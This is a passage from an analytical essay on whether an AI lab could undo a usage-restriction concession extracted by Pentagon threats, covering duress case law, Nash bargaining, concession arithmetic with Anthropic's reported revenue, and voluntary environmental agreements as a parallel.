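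The Court of Claims used the same three-part test in *Urban Plumbing & Heating Co. v. United States* (1969), a case about work on the heating and power plant of an Air Force base in Alaska. After 1982 these disputes went to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, a different court from the D.C. Circuit that ruled on Anthropic's exclusion. In *Systems Technology Associates, Inc. v. United States* (1983), the Federal Circuit appeared to relax the test. It wrote that an act within the government's powers could still support a claim if it "violates notions of fair dealing by virtue of its coercive effect". According to the law firm Cohen Seglias, the decision also covered coercive acts that only "enhanced" a contractor's difficulties. But the contractor lost because it could not show that the government's delay over an audit had caused its financial trouble. Later contractors failed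 for similar reasons. One got into difficulty through its own gross negligence, and another lost its money in a hurricane.

### A contractor that won

The Federal Circuit decided *Rumsfeld v. Freedom NY, Inc* (2003) partly in a contractor's favour. Freedom NY's only business was a $17.2 million Pentagon contract to make combat rations. The Pentagon had agreed to pay 95 per cent of Freedom's costs as work went on but often paid late or not at all. On 3 October 1986 an official approved a payment of $700,000. Other officials held it back and told Freedom that it would get the money only if it signed a contract change, Modification 29, that gave up nearly all its claims. Freedom signed four days later.

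The judges cancelled that release. They explained that government pressure is coercive only if it is wrongful, and that it can be wrongful in three ways:

1. The government acts illegally, meaning against a statute or regulation.
2. It breaks an express term of the contract without honestly believing that the contract allows the act.
3. It breaks the duty of good faith and fair dealing that the law reads into every contract.

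The contract allowed officials to withhold payment for poor performance but not to force Freedom to give up its rights. Government lawyers argued that Freedom had been in default anyway. The judges answered that the government must defend the reason it had at the time and cannot invent a better one afterwards.

The same company lost on an earlier release, Modification 25, signed in May 1986. The Federal Circuit sent that question back to the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, which found no duress in *Freedom NY, Inc*, even though the Pentagon was withholding more than $5.3 million when Freedom signed. Freedom's president had described the signing without mentioning coercion. He had also testified that he would have refused to sign without a side agreement about future help, which the board took as a sign that he had a choice. The modification included a statement that the parties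 had made it "free from duress or coercion", and Freedom first alleged duress eight and a half months later.

Contractors have since won duress claims. In 2018 the board cancelled a $375,000 settlement between the Army Corps of Engineers and NALCO, a small contractor. The Corps had caused the company's cash shortage, so it "had no right to terminate for default and therefore no right to threaten" to do so, as quoted in SmallGovCon's *Government’s Default Termination Threat Was Improper Coercion, Says ASBCA*. The contracting officer knew that the owner faced personal financial ruin, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Threats, Coercion, and Duress* (2018).

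### Hard bargaining and lawful threats

NALCO's success depended on the Corps having no right to end the contract for default. When officials honestly believe they have that right, contractors usually lose. The board rejected a claim by another contractor, Sand Point Services, that a similar threat had forced it to sign a release. PubKGroup, which reports on federal contracting, described such pressure in its summary of the ruling as "just hardball, not duress". Judges have good reason to protect such threats, because a customer that could not mention its contractual rights in a negotiation would have to sue to use them, and few disputes would settle.

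A company can't cancel an agreement for duress if the government did nothing wrong, even if the company had no alternative and openly objected. *North Star Steel Co. v. United States* (2007), another Federal Circuit decision, concerned a steel mill in Arizona. A federal power agency owned the only suitable transmission lines, and the mill paid it in electricity for balancing the mill's uneven demand. The contract called for the two sides to negotiate a payment based on the agency's costs, but after nearly two years they had failed to agree. North Star then accepted the agency's formula under protest because the new charge, even if unreasonable, was lower than the existing one. A trial judge found duress and awarded North Star $1,521,626. The Federal Circuit overturned the award. The protest showed that North Star had agreed unwillingly, but nobody had proved that the agency acted illegally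 or negotiated in bad faith.

English law goes a little further in principle. In *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021), the UK Supreme Court confirmed that a threat to do something lawful can amount to duress. Times Travel was a small agency that sold almost nothing but flights to and from Pakistan, and the airline was the only one flying there directly. During a dispute over unpaid commission, the airline cut the agency's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60 and gave notice to end their arrangement, as it was entitled to do. After the airline refused to let a director of the agency take a draft away for legal advice, the agency signed a new agreement that gave up its claim to the old commission.

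All five judges ruled for the airline but disagreed about the test. Lord Hodge, writing for four of them, limited lawful-act duress to "reprehensible" conduct. English courts had found such duress in two situations, when a person exploits knowledge of someone's crime and when a person uses underhand means to make an opponent vulnerable and then pressures them to waive a legal claim. Lord Burrows would have asked whether the airline had deliberately made the agency more vulnerable and then made a demand in bad faith. The agency failed on his test too, because the airline honestly believed it did not owe the commission.

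An American judge might have reached the same result by different reasoning. English law has no general duty of good faith in contracts, but American law reads one into every contract. Under American law, Times Travel could therefore have argued that the airline abused its control over tickets to escape a debt. The airline would have answered that it was using a contractual right, and the Federal Circuit has said that using a legitimate right does not violate good faith.

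The UK Supreme Court returned to state pressure in *The Law Debenture Trust Corporation plc v Ukraine* (2023). Ukraine said Russia had forced it to borrow $3 billion in 2013 by restricting trade and threatening military force. Most of the judges held that trade restrictions are a normal part of statecraft and cannot be duress by themselves, but they let Ukraine's argument about military threats go to trial. Lord Carnwath would have let a trial judge consider both kinds of pressure together, as parts of one campaign. The majority's view of statecraft fits a dispute between two governments better than one between a government and its own citizens. A company has constitutional rights against its own government that limit the economic pressure officials may use.

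### Lost sales, lost customers and the choice of baseline

Whether a proposal is a threat depends on what the person's resulting situation is compared with, which philosophers call the baseline. In "Coercion" (1969), Robert Nozick defines a threat as a proposal that would leave the person worse off than the normal or morally expected course of events, and an offer as one that would leave the person better off. He imagines a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one day promises to skip the beating in return for a task. This is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with how anyone should treat a person. When the two baselines conflict, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers, so the slave faces a threat.

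Under that rule, proposing to end a supplier's contract could also be a threat. If the Pentagon normally renews, the supplier prefers that baseline to one in which it has no right to renewal. But Nozick did not think every threat is wrong, so the rule does not settle whether the supplier should be able to cancel an agreement it signs.

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) fits the law more closely. He studied court decisions and concluded that a person can escape an agreement only if the other side's proposal was wrongful and left no acceptable choice. Whether a proposal is wrongful depends on what the person had a right to expect from the other side. Kostritsky's *Stepping Out of the Morass of Duress Cases* contrasts such "moral baseline" theories with an older approach that asks whether the threat overcame the victim's will. The older approach does little to explain *Fruhauf* or *North Star*,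 where the companies agreed unwillingly and still lost.

On Wertheimer's approach, an AI company has no right to the Pentagon's future orders, so it loses only a benefit if the Pentagon stops buying. But the company can ordinarily sell to a military contractor's civilian business without the Pentagon's permission, so an official who forbids those sales takes away something the company already had.

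A supply-chain-risk designation falls between the two. Keeping a model out of the Pentagon's own systems looks like a buyer's choice, even when a contractor does the buying. But labeling the company a danger to national security also affects customers who have nothing to do with the Pentagon. The baseline alone cannot settle this case, because the company's rights depend partly on what Congress allowed officials to do. The first example is also less clear than it seems, because the supplier depends on the Pentagon, which is by far the largest American buyer of classified military software. A company that built a product for that market cannot simply find another customer.

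### Whether an extorted promise binds morally

A company might also feel bound by its word, whatever a court would decide. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that a person who promises a ransom to a robber must pay it unless the law cancels the promise. He reasoned that the person received his life in return, and that fear is a common reason for making agreements. Hobbes needed this conclusion because he thought people also submit to governments out of fear.

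David Hume objected in his *Treatise of Human Nature* that we hold a wounded man to his promise to pay a surgeon but don't hold a man to his promise to pay a robber, though both promise out of fear. Courts similarly distinguish a contractor ruined by a hurricane from one whose customer caused its distress. Many modern philosophers would add that a wrongdoer should not gain a right by doing wrong.

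Margaret Gilbert partly defended Hobbes in "Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation" (1993). She thinks that two people who make an agreement commit themselves jointly, and that neither can undo that commitment alone, even if one of them was coerced into it. But the obligation is only one consideration, and a coerced person may be fully justified in breaking the agreement. On this view, a company that gave in to an unlawful threat would still owe the Pentagon an explanation, and perhaps notice, before it stopped complying.

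The argument that wrongdoers should not profit is strongest when the person who made the threat receives the benefit. If officials used an unlawful threat to make a company test its models for biological risks, the benefit would go to the public, which did nothing wrong. The company would have a good complaint against the officials but a weaker moral reason to stop testing.

### A lab that signs two hours before the deadline

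Suppose an AI lab supplies a model to the Pentagon under a two-year agreement with restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On a Tuesday an official tells the lab's chief executive to accept an "all lawful uses" term by 5 p.m. on Friday. If she refuses, the Pentagon will designate the lab a supply-chain risk and forbid military contractors from doing any business with it. At 3 p.m. on Friday she signs a modification that deletes both restrictions. Some months later the lab wants to restore them.

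The lab first has to prove that the threat caused the signature. Its best evidence would date from that week: drafts in which it refused the term, the ultimatum in writing, messages from worried customers, and board minutes recording why the directors changed their minds. A press release welcoming the new term would weaken its case, as would testimony like that of Freedom's president, who had a different reason for signing. Government lawyers would argue that the lab wanted the revenue and that rivals had accepted similar terms without a threat.

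The official also made a lawful threat, since the lab would clearly have lost its contract if it had refused. Under the *Restatement*, the improper threat must have contributed substantially to the lab's decision to sign, but it need not be the only cause. A lab that earns 2 per cent of its revenue from the Pentagon and half from companies that also supply the military could argue persuasively that the ban on contractors made the difference. A lab that depends on Pentagon money would find it harder to separate the effect of the ban from the effect of losing the contract.

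### If the threat was unlawful

In the first version of the case, a court holds that no statute allowed the ban on contractors and that officials threatened the designation to punish the lab for its public statements. The threat is then wrongful because it was illegal, which is the first of the Federal Circuit's grounds. That ground has no exception for officials who honestly misunderstood the law. The exception in *Freedom NY* covers only mistakes about what the contract allows.

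The case would then probably depend on whether the lab had a reasonable alternative to signing. Government lawyers would point to Anthropic, which won a preliminary injunction in California 17 days after it sued, and argue that the lab could have done the same.

The lab can answer that its chief executive could not have known on Friday afternoon how quickly a judge would act, and that the injunction did not cover the exclusion the D.C. Circuit later upheld. Winning might also not have repaired the damage. A court can set aside an unlawful designation, but the government's legal immunity generally bars damages for customers who left in the meantime. *Totem* supports the lab because the judges considered whether the company in that case could survive the wait.

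Much therefore depends on the lab's finances. Anthropic could afford months in court, but a smaller lab might show that its lender would have called in a loan within a week of a designation, or that its main customer could leave immediately under its contract. Government lawyers would cite *Fruhauf* and reply that the lab had chosen its own loans. But Fruhauf had borrowed knowing that its contract allowed a price revision, whereas lenders and borrowers don't normally plan for an illegal order to a company's customers. *Freedom NY* is the closer precedent, because the government's own misconduct caused most of the contractor's distress.

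A rich lab would probably lose even in this version of the case, because it could have refused, sued and survived. That alternative would have been expensive but reasonable.

### If the threat was lawful

In the second version, the official threatens only an exclusion under section 4713, gives the notice Congress required, and leaves the lab's other customers alone. The D.C. Circuit's broad reading of "manipulate" still stands. The exclusion would then be legal, and the lab's agreement contains no promise that the Pentagon won't use that power.

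The lab could still claim a breach of good faith. It would argue that Congress created the exclusion power to protect military systems and that the official used it to win a contract negotiation, much as officials in *Freedom NY* used a payment clause to obtain a release. The Pentagon could reply persuasively that, on the D.C. Circuit's reading, the lab's restrictions are the risk, so an official who offers to drop the exclusion if the lab drops the restrictions is serving the statute's purpose. The Pentagon would also note that the lab had time to object during the notice period and then 60 days to go to court.

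The lab probably could not cancel the agreement under the *Restatement*'s category for illegitimate uses of power, because the new terms would also have to be unfair. The term Google and xAI accepted is evidence that the new terms were not unfair. The lab's strongest evidence would be a document showing that officials never believed in the risk. But section 4713 requires a genuine finding of risk, so the document would show that the threat was unlawful, which is the first version of the case.

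### Protest and ratification

In either version, it would help the lab to send the contracting officer a short letter on Friday afternoon. The letter should say that the lab is signing because of the threat, name the harm it fears, and reserve the right to cancel. In *North Star* the government accepted that such a protest showed unwillingness. But an official angry enough to make the threat might treat the letter as a refusal and carry out the threat. A lab that is afraid to send the letter can at least record its reasons in board minutes and tell its lawyers the same day.

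The lab can lose its right to cancel by ratifying the agreement. It does so if, after the pressure ends, it shows that it accepts the agreement, uses its benefits in a way inconsistent with cancelling, or waits unreasonably long to object. There is no fixed deadline. Loral waited about a year and kept its claim because it had reason to fear that Austin would stop deliveries again.

It is hard to say when the pressure on the lab ends. The deadline passes on Friday, but the official keeps the same legal power and can repeat the threat on Monday. The lab could reasonably stay silent while he has that power. A final court ruling against such designations, a written withdrawal of the threat, or a new administration with a different policy would weaken the lab's excuse for silence, and it should then object within weeks. Accepting payment for work it has to do anyway is fairly safe if the lab has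 reserved its rights. Signing an extension on the same terms, or bidding for more work under them, would look like acceptance of the agreement.

The Pentagon might ask the lab to sign a statement that nobody coerced it. Logically, such a statement proves little if it was obtained by the same threat, but Freedom's contract contained one, and the board listed it among the facts before ruling against the company.

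### The court and the remedy

The lab could challenge the threatened designation before a district judge like Lin, but district courts generally cannot cancel a federal contract on contract-law grounds. For an ordinary purchase, the Contract Disputes Act requires the lab to submit a claim to the contracting officer first. If the officer rejects it, the lab can appeal to the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within a year. Appeals from either go to the Federal Circuit.

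The Act does not cover every agreement. It did not apply to North Star because the government was selling a service, so the company's case went ahead under the Tucker Act, an older law on claims against the United States. The Pentagon also buys new technology through "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the normal purchasing rules. A lab with one of these would probably have to rely on the Tucker Act too. Because that law mainly provides for awards of money, a judge might be able to compensate the lab but not declare that its surveillance restriction was back in force.

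If the lab supplied its model through a partner such as Palantir, it would be trying to cancel a contract with the partner, which did not make the threat. The *Restatement* protects a partner that had no reason to know of the threat and either paid for the new terms or relied on them. In a dispute as public as Anthropic's, a partner would struggle to claim that it did not know of the threat.

If the lab wins before the right tribunal, the modification is cancelled and the old agreement returns with both restrictions. The Pentagon can then end that agreement for its own convenience and buy from a rival. The lab cannot recover profits from future contracts it might have won, which the Federal Circuit called too "remote and uncertain" in Freedom's case. Nor can a court undo surveillance that took place while the modification was in force. Duress law served Freedom and NALCO well because they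 wanted to escape releases so that they could claim money, but it is a poor way to recover a limit on use from a customer that is free to leave.

### Signers with a real claim

A small or indebted lab has the best claim if it already had a contract with restrictions, gave them up because officials threatened its other customers without legal authority, and objected in writing as soon as it safely could. The existing contract matters because it creates the duty of good faith. A newcomer that accepts "all lawful uses" to get its first Pentagon contract can argue only that the pressure was illegal.

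A large, well-funded lab has a much weaker duress claim, even if the threat was unlawful, because it could have fought in court as Anthropic did. A lab that risked losing only Pentagon business has almost no claim, and OpenAI appears to be in that position. Fear of being treated like Anthropic would not be enough unless the government also threatened the company itself, openly or implicitly.

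## Calculating when it pays to give in

Courts rarely cancel agreements for duress, so a lab facing an ultimatum should assume that any agreement it signs will bind it. It has to decide before the deadline whether the concession is worth making. Bargaining theory can help by showing how much a threat is worth to the official who makes it and which facts the lab most needs to know.

### Bargaining under a threat

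In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash studied two parties who can create something of value together if they agree on how to share it. Each party's disagreement payoff is what it would have without a deal. Nash listed conditions that a reasonable division should meet, such as treating identical parties identically, and proved that only one division meets them all. That division maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their disagreement payoffs.

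Suppose that an agreement between a lab and a government is worth S in total, that the two can divide this value in money, and that their disagreement payoffs are dL and dG. By agreeing, they gain S − dL − dG between them. The product of two gains with a fixed sum is largest when the gains are equal, so the lab gets its disagreement payoff plus half of the total gain:

dL + ½(S − dL − dG)

The lab's payoff equals ½(S + dL − dG), so it rises with what the lab would get without a deal (dL) and falls with what the government would get without one (dG).

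Other models also lead to an equal split. In Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020), each side chooses how tough to be, and being tougher raises the risk that the talks collapse. Two similar sides each get half, but a side that is more afraid of risk gets less. A small lab that a designation could bankrupt would therefore probably get worse terms than a rich one facing the same threat.

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to threats. Each side first announces what it will do if the talks fail, and those threats then determine the disagreement payoffs. Suppose the government threatens a punishment that would cost the lab x and the government itself c. The disagreement payoffs become dL − x and dG − c, and the lab now gets:

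½(S + dL − x − dG + c)

The threat lowers the lab's payoff by (x − c)/2 and raises the government's by the same amount. The government gains from the threat without carrying it out, as long as the punishment would hurt the lab more than it would hurt the government.

Suppose, for illustration, that S is 200 and both disagreement payoffs are zero, so each side gets 100 without a threat. If x is 600 and c is 100, the threat lowers the lab's payoff by 250, to −150, and raises the government's to 350. A negative payoff means the lab gives up more than the contract is worth to it, perhaps by deleting its restrictions and accepting a low price. It still signs because refusing would leave it with −600.

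If a court has an even chance of blocking the harm, the expected value of x falls to 300, and the lab's payoff rises to 100 − (300 − 100)/2, which is 0. The prospect of a court order is therefore worth 150 to the lab, even if nobody ever sues. This calculation assumes that the government bears its full cost of 100 whatever the court decides, as it might if the threat alone made other suppliers wary. If a court order also saved the government its own costs, the expected value of c would be 50 and the lab's payoff would be −25.

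The formula also predicts that a calculating official will choose the threat with the largest difference between x and c, which may not be the most destructive one. Forbidding contractors to deal with a lab badly damages the lab but can also hurt the military. Understanding AI, a newsletter, warned before the February deadline that companies with mostly private customers might drop the Pentagon rather than Claude. Trade associations later told the California court about terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and said their members might have to re-engineer the products they sell to the government.

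### What the formula leaves out

The equal split requires something the two sides can divide. A usage restriction is hard to divide, because a contract either permits mass surveillance or forbids it. The political scientist James Fearon considered this problem in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), a paper on why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off. He doubted that indivisible issues explain many wars, since one side can usually compensate the other with something else.

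In late March, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described a possible payment of this kind, in which Anthropic might accept terms on lawful use and also donate to Trump Accounts, a government scheme of investment accounts for children. But a payment helps only if each side would give up its position for enough in return. Anthropic told the court that dropping the restrictions would "contradict our deeply held values", and a source familiar with Hegseth's thinking told Axios that there was nothing to discuss until the company accepted any lawful use. If both meant it, no way of dividing the value would have satisfied them.

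The formula also assumes that both sides know all the numbers. In February, Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors to choose from. A month later, insiders told Axios that rival models might need months to come close to Claude for military work. Hegseth had reason to understate how much the Pentagon needed Claude, and Anthropic had as much reason to understate its fear of a designation. Fearon thought that private information and the incentive to misrepresent it were a major cause of wars, because each side may hold out believing that the other is bluffing.

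The most serious omission is whether the government would carry out its threat. Nash assumed that a party has to do what it threatened if the talks fail, though he recognised that it would usually rather not. The economist Thomas Schelling explored this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Nobody has to act on a threat that works, but if it fails, the party that made it must either back down or accept the harm it would suffer from carrying out a punishment that no longer achieves its purpose. It can make the threat more credible by limiting its own choices in advance, for instance by staking its reputation on the threat or sending a negotiator who has no authority to compromise.

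The Pentagon committed itself in two ways. Hegseth's January memorandum left Michael little room to grant exceptions, and the day before the deadline the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, publicly repeated the ultimatum and the penalty. Amodei committed himself the same day by publishing his refusal. Schelling warned that two parties who both commit themselves in this way can end up with an outcome neither wanted. Michael's "very close" email, sent after the designation, suggests that something like this may have happened.

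A threat is more credible when the same parties expect to deal with each other again. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, extended Nash's theory to repeated dealings and found that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there. The Pentagon also negotiates with many suppliers who watch how it treats the others. An official might therefore accept the losses from punishing one lab if he thinks the example will make the rest more compliant. Judge Lin found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. A lab that considers only the technology the government would lose by punishing it could badly underestimate the danger. Understanding AI predicted that Hegseth would regret carrying out either of his threats, but he carried one out.

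### The concession rule

A lab rarely knows S or dG, but it can use a simpler rule that needs only its own estimates. Let K be the cost of giving up the commitment, p the chance that the government punishes a refusal, and H the expected harm if it does. The lab should concede only if

K < p × H.

If the harm would be 600 and the chance of punishment is one half, the lab should refuse whenever the commitment is worth more than 300 to it.

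But conceding may not remove the danger. If the government would still punish the lab with probability q, conceding reduces the risk by only p − q. With p at 50 per cent and q at 40 per cent, conceding saves the lab an expected 60 instead of 300. The government's later argument about tampering with future models implied that Anthropic was in this position. The cost K should also include any further demands that a first concession encourages.

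### Anthropic's revenue at risk

Anthropic's executives estimated the harm in court declarations in March. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, said it depended on how customers interpreted the government's actions, according to the text of his declaration in The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court*. If customers thought the actions covered only their work for the Pentagon, Anthropic risked losing hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue. If they feared losing federal contracts over any dealings with Anthropic, it might lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers. Allowing for how likely each customer was to take the broader view, Rao estimated that Anthropic could lose "multiple billions of dollars" of 2026 revenue across the whole company.

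Two colleagues gave more detail, which The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists. Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of public-sector business, expected to lose at once more than $150 million a year in existing and expected Pentagon work. If contractors cut ties as well, public-sector revenue of more than $500 million a year could shrink or disappear. Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, described private deals already in trouble:

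- A partner had switched to a rival model for a project at the Food and Drug Administration, which eliminated expected revenue of more than $100 million.
- The dispute had disrupted talks with financial institutions worth about $180 million.
- One customer had paused a $15 million contract, and another had cut a $10 million contract to $5 million.

Smith's examples total about $300 million, more than half of it from talks that might still have succeeded. The evidence of actual losses therefore supports a figure in the hundreds of millions. The billions were a forecast of what frightened customers might do, made by a company that needed to convince a judge it faced serious harm. Four days before the lawsuit, Amodei had assured customers that the designation did not affect the "vast majority" of them. He was describing the designation's legal scope, so his statement does not contradict Rao's,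 but each man chose the emphasis that suited his audience.

Insiders cited by Axios put the figure much higher, at tens of billions of dollars in direct and indirect contracts over the coming years. The D.C. Circuit, however, thought the financial risk was fairly limited.

The table below applies the rule to these estimates. The sources give only rough totals, so $300 million stands for "hundreds of millions", $3 billion for "multiple billions" and $20 billion for "tens of billions". The chances of punishment are invented. Each cell shows the highest cost of giving up the commitment at which conceding would still pay.

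| Harm if punished | 25% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $75 million | $150 million | $270 million |
| $3 billion | $750 million | $1.5 billion | $2.7 billion |
| $20 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion | $18 billion |

The highest figure is 240 times the lowest, so someone who already knew which answer they wanted could find a respectable estimate to support it. A company that valued its restrictions at $1 billion, for example, would refuse in four of the nine cells and concede in the other five.

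Estimating the chance of each kind of harm separately can narrow the range. A company that refused could be nearly sure of losing the Pentagon's own business, but the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings was much more likely to fail in court. If a lab is certain to lose $300 million of Pentagon work and has one chance in four of losing another $3 billion, its expected loss is $1.05 billion.

Even a lab that wins in court suffers losses while it waits for a ruling. The setbacks Smith described all happened within ten days of Hegseth's announcement, before any judge had ruled. The final legal outcome was also very hard to predict in February and remained uncertain nine months later.

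Lost revenue is also an imperfect measure of harm. A lab that loses a customer no longer has to pay for the computing power to serve it, so its profits fall by less than its revenue. But Anthropic depended heavily on outside money. Rao said the company had raised more than $60 billion from investors and earned a little over $5 billion in revenue since it began selling its products. If investors had lost confidence, it might have been unable to pay for its next models, which would have hurt it far more than losing the Pentagon's business.

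### What it costs to give up a restriction

The losses from conceding are even harder to estimate. Some come from difficulty in keeping and recruiting staff. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Amodei's position had won his employees' support and could help Anthropic recruit idealistic engineers before it sold shares to the public. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI, which did sign, lost at least one senior employee over the controversy, its head of hardware and robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski. One departure matters little to a large company, but Anthropic would probably have lost more by signing, because its reputation for safety is a large part of why researchers join it.

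Google had less to lose because it had dropped its own ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Employee protests in 2018 had persuaded it not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Fortune noted that similar protests failed in 2026.

Some of the harm from giving in falls on people outside the company. If the Pentagon used a model to monitor Americans, those people would bear most of the harm. A lab that counts only its own losses would leave this out and concede more readily than the public would want. A lab may also decide to keep some commitments whatever it loses, in which case the rule does not apply.

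Anthropic's later results make refusing look cheap. In February, Understanding AI put Anthropic's projected revenue for 2026 at $18 billion. Revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), citing a filing with the securities regulator, put the annual run rate at about $81 billion by the end of October. A $3 billion loss would have been a sixth of the year's expected revenue in February, but less than 4 per cent of the annual run rate in October.

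However, nobody in February could have relied on such growth. Lin's injunction also blocked the broadest measures from 26 March, so these results do not show what would have happened if the government had enforced all of them. It is also unknown how much Anthropic would have earned without the dispute. Refusing could cost a lab with slower growth more.

### How a willing rival changes the sum

A government loses less by punishing a lab it can easily replace. In the invented example, the lab's payoff was −150 when the government would lose 100 by punishing it. If a rival's model could replace most of what contractors and agencies would lose, the government's loss might fall to 20, and the lab's payoff would drop to −190. The government also becomes more likely to carry out the threat, which probably matters more.

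A rival supplier weakens the lab's bargaining position even if nobody threatens the lab. Suppose the government could get a value of 80 from the rival if its talks with the lab failed. The lab's share of an ordinary deal would then fall from 100 to 60. This is normal competition, and the lab has no grounds to complain about it.

The Pentagon had such alternatives by the end of February. xAI agreed to classified work that week, and talks with Google and OpenAI were under way, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. In the letter, the employees accused the Pentagon of trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in". They said this would work only if the companies did not know where the others stood, as Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported. Just over 200 people had signed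 by 26 February, and the total later reached nearly 900.

A game with two labs shows when the letter's argument holds. The numbers are again invented. A lab that keeps its restriction and isn't punished scores 0. A lab that concedes loses 100, but gains 20 in extra business if the other lab refuses. A lab that is punished loses 600. If only one lab refuses, the government has an even chance of punishing it, so its expected loss is 300. If both refuse, punishing them would leave the government without a good supplier, so the chance falls to 10 per cent and each lab's expected loss to 60.

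| | Lab B refuses | Lab B concedes |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A refuses** | A: −60, B: −60 | A: −300, B: −80 |
| **Lab A concedes** | A: −80, B: −300 | A: −100, B: −100 |

If Lab A expects Lab B to refuse, it should refuse too, because −60 is better than −80. If it expects Lab B to concede, it should concede too, because −100 is better than −300. Both labs prefer refusing together to conceding together, but either outcome is stable once both labs expect it.

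Joint refusal can still break down easily, because a lab that refuses alone loses so much. With these numbers, Lab A should refuse only if it is at least 91 per cent sure that B will too. A reliable statement of B's position would therefore be very valuable to A, as argued in the letter.

Information is not enough to keep both labs refusing if the reward for conceding alone is large. Suppose the lab that concedes alone wins 50 in extra business instead of 20. It then scores −50, which is better than the −60 it would get if both refused. Each lab now does better by conceding, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither conceded. Only an agreement that the labs could enforce on each other would prevent this. The reward from a Pentagon contract for a model approved for classified work could well be that large, because the first supplier to build its product into military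 systems is hard to replace.

The real situation was worse for the labs than this game because there were more than two of them. Once xAI had agreed, the others could no longer leave the Pentagon without a supplier. A joint refusal by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would still have left the Pentagon worse off, since insiders cited by Axios thought xAI's model, Grok, would also need months to approach Claude.

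Antitrust law also makes a formal pact risky. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that a group of lawyers in Washington had illegally fixed prices when they stopped representing poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The lawyers had said they were acting for their clients' rights. Labs that jointly refused a surveillance term would have a better defence, because they would not be fixing a price, but a judge might still see a boycott of a customer. Each lab can more safely publish its own limits for the others to read.

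### Promises made to avert a law

Officials who want a new safety promise often threaten a law that would apply to the whole industry. Environmental economists have studied this kind of bargain for decades, because polluters often promise to clean up when they fear regulation. In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Segerson and Miceli (1998) concluded that whether such agreements are good or bad for the environment depends on, among other things, how likely the law is and whether the firm or the regulator has more bargaining power.

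A simplified version of their model shows why the likelihood matters. Suppose a firm's cost equals the square of its effort, so doubling the effort costs four times as much. A law would require effort e, and it has a chance p of passing. If the firm promises nothing, its expected cost is p × e². It will accept a voluntary effort v only if v² is no more than p × e², which means that

v ≤ √p × e.

If the law has a 25 per cent chance of passing, the firm will promise at most half of what the law would require. If the chance is 1 per cent, it will still promise up to a tenth, because the first steps cost little. A company's willingness to sign a modest pledge is therefore weak evidence that it expects regulation.

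Officials who care only about the expected amount of effort should accept anything above p × e, which is a quarter of the legal standard when p is 25 per cent. Any promise between a quarter and a half of the standard would then suit both sides. Such a range always exists when the law is possible but not certain, because √p is then larger than p. In an earlier working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli (1997) likewise found that a mutually beneficial agreement with a single firm always exists, and that the firm generally makes more effort when a law is more likely.

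Voluntary action can also be cheaper than obeying a law, because the firm chooses its own methods. If the same effort would cost 50 per cent more under the law, a firm facing a 25 per cent chance of legislation would promise up to 61 per cent of the legal standard, compared with 50 per cent if the costs were equal. This is the best economic argument for letting AI companies design their own controls. The model may also explain why the companies promised so little in the September accord, since the White House was resisting new safety rules when they signed it.

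When several firms face the threat of a law, each would like the others to do the work of preventing it. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that faces a tax unless it meets a joint target, and found that some of the firms have a reason to take part even if others don't. If four firms would each pay 10 under the tax, and the target costs 24 in total to meet, three firms can meet it for 8 each while the fourth does nothing. None of the three wants to leave, because the remaining two would have to pay 12 each and would prefer the tax, so all four would pay 10. An agreement can therefore work even if some firms stay out, but those that join bear a cost that their competitors avoid.

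### What voluntary environmental programmes achieved

According to Mazurek's *Government-Sponsored Voluntary Programs for Firms*, American regulators and trade associations started 42 voluntary environmental initiatives between 1988 and the late 1990s, and more than 7,000 companies and other organisations had joined by 1998. One of the most studied is the 33/50 programme, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched in 1991. The agency asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995. Total releases had halved by 1994, a year ahead of the target.

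Economists disagree about how much of the fall the programme caused. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon found in 1999 that it had significantly reduced releases by chemical companies. In 2006, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran excluded two ozone-depleting chemicals that the law already required companies to phase out, and found no reduction in most industries that she could credit to the programme.

Companies may also have joined in the hope of gentler treatment. Innes and Sam (2008) quote the EPA's promise that joining the programme would not affect enforcement, but they found that the agency inspected participants less often in later years. They also found that participants cut their pollution, so the leniency may have encouraged something useful. AI companies that sign a White House pledge could similarly expect friendlier officials, whether or not anyone offers this openly.

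The evidence that the threat of regulation matters is fairly good. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett reported in 2000 that toxic emissions fell faster in American states where more people belonged to environmental groups, which made strict new rules more likely. Programmes with little threat or checking have done worse. The chemical industry created its Responsible Care programme after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members had reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside it. At the time, the programme had no outside inspections and no real penalty for members who did nothing.

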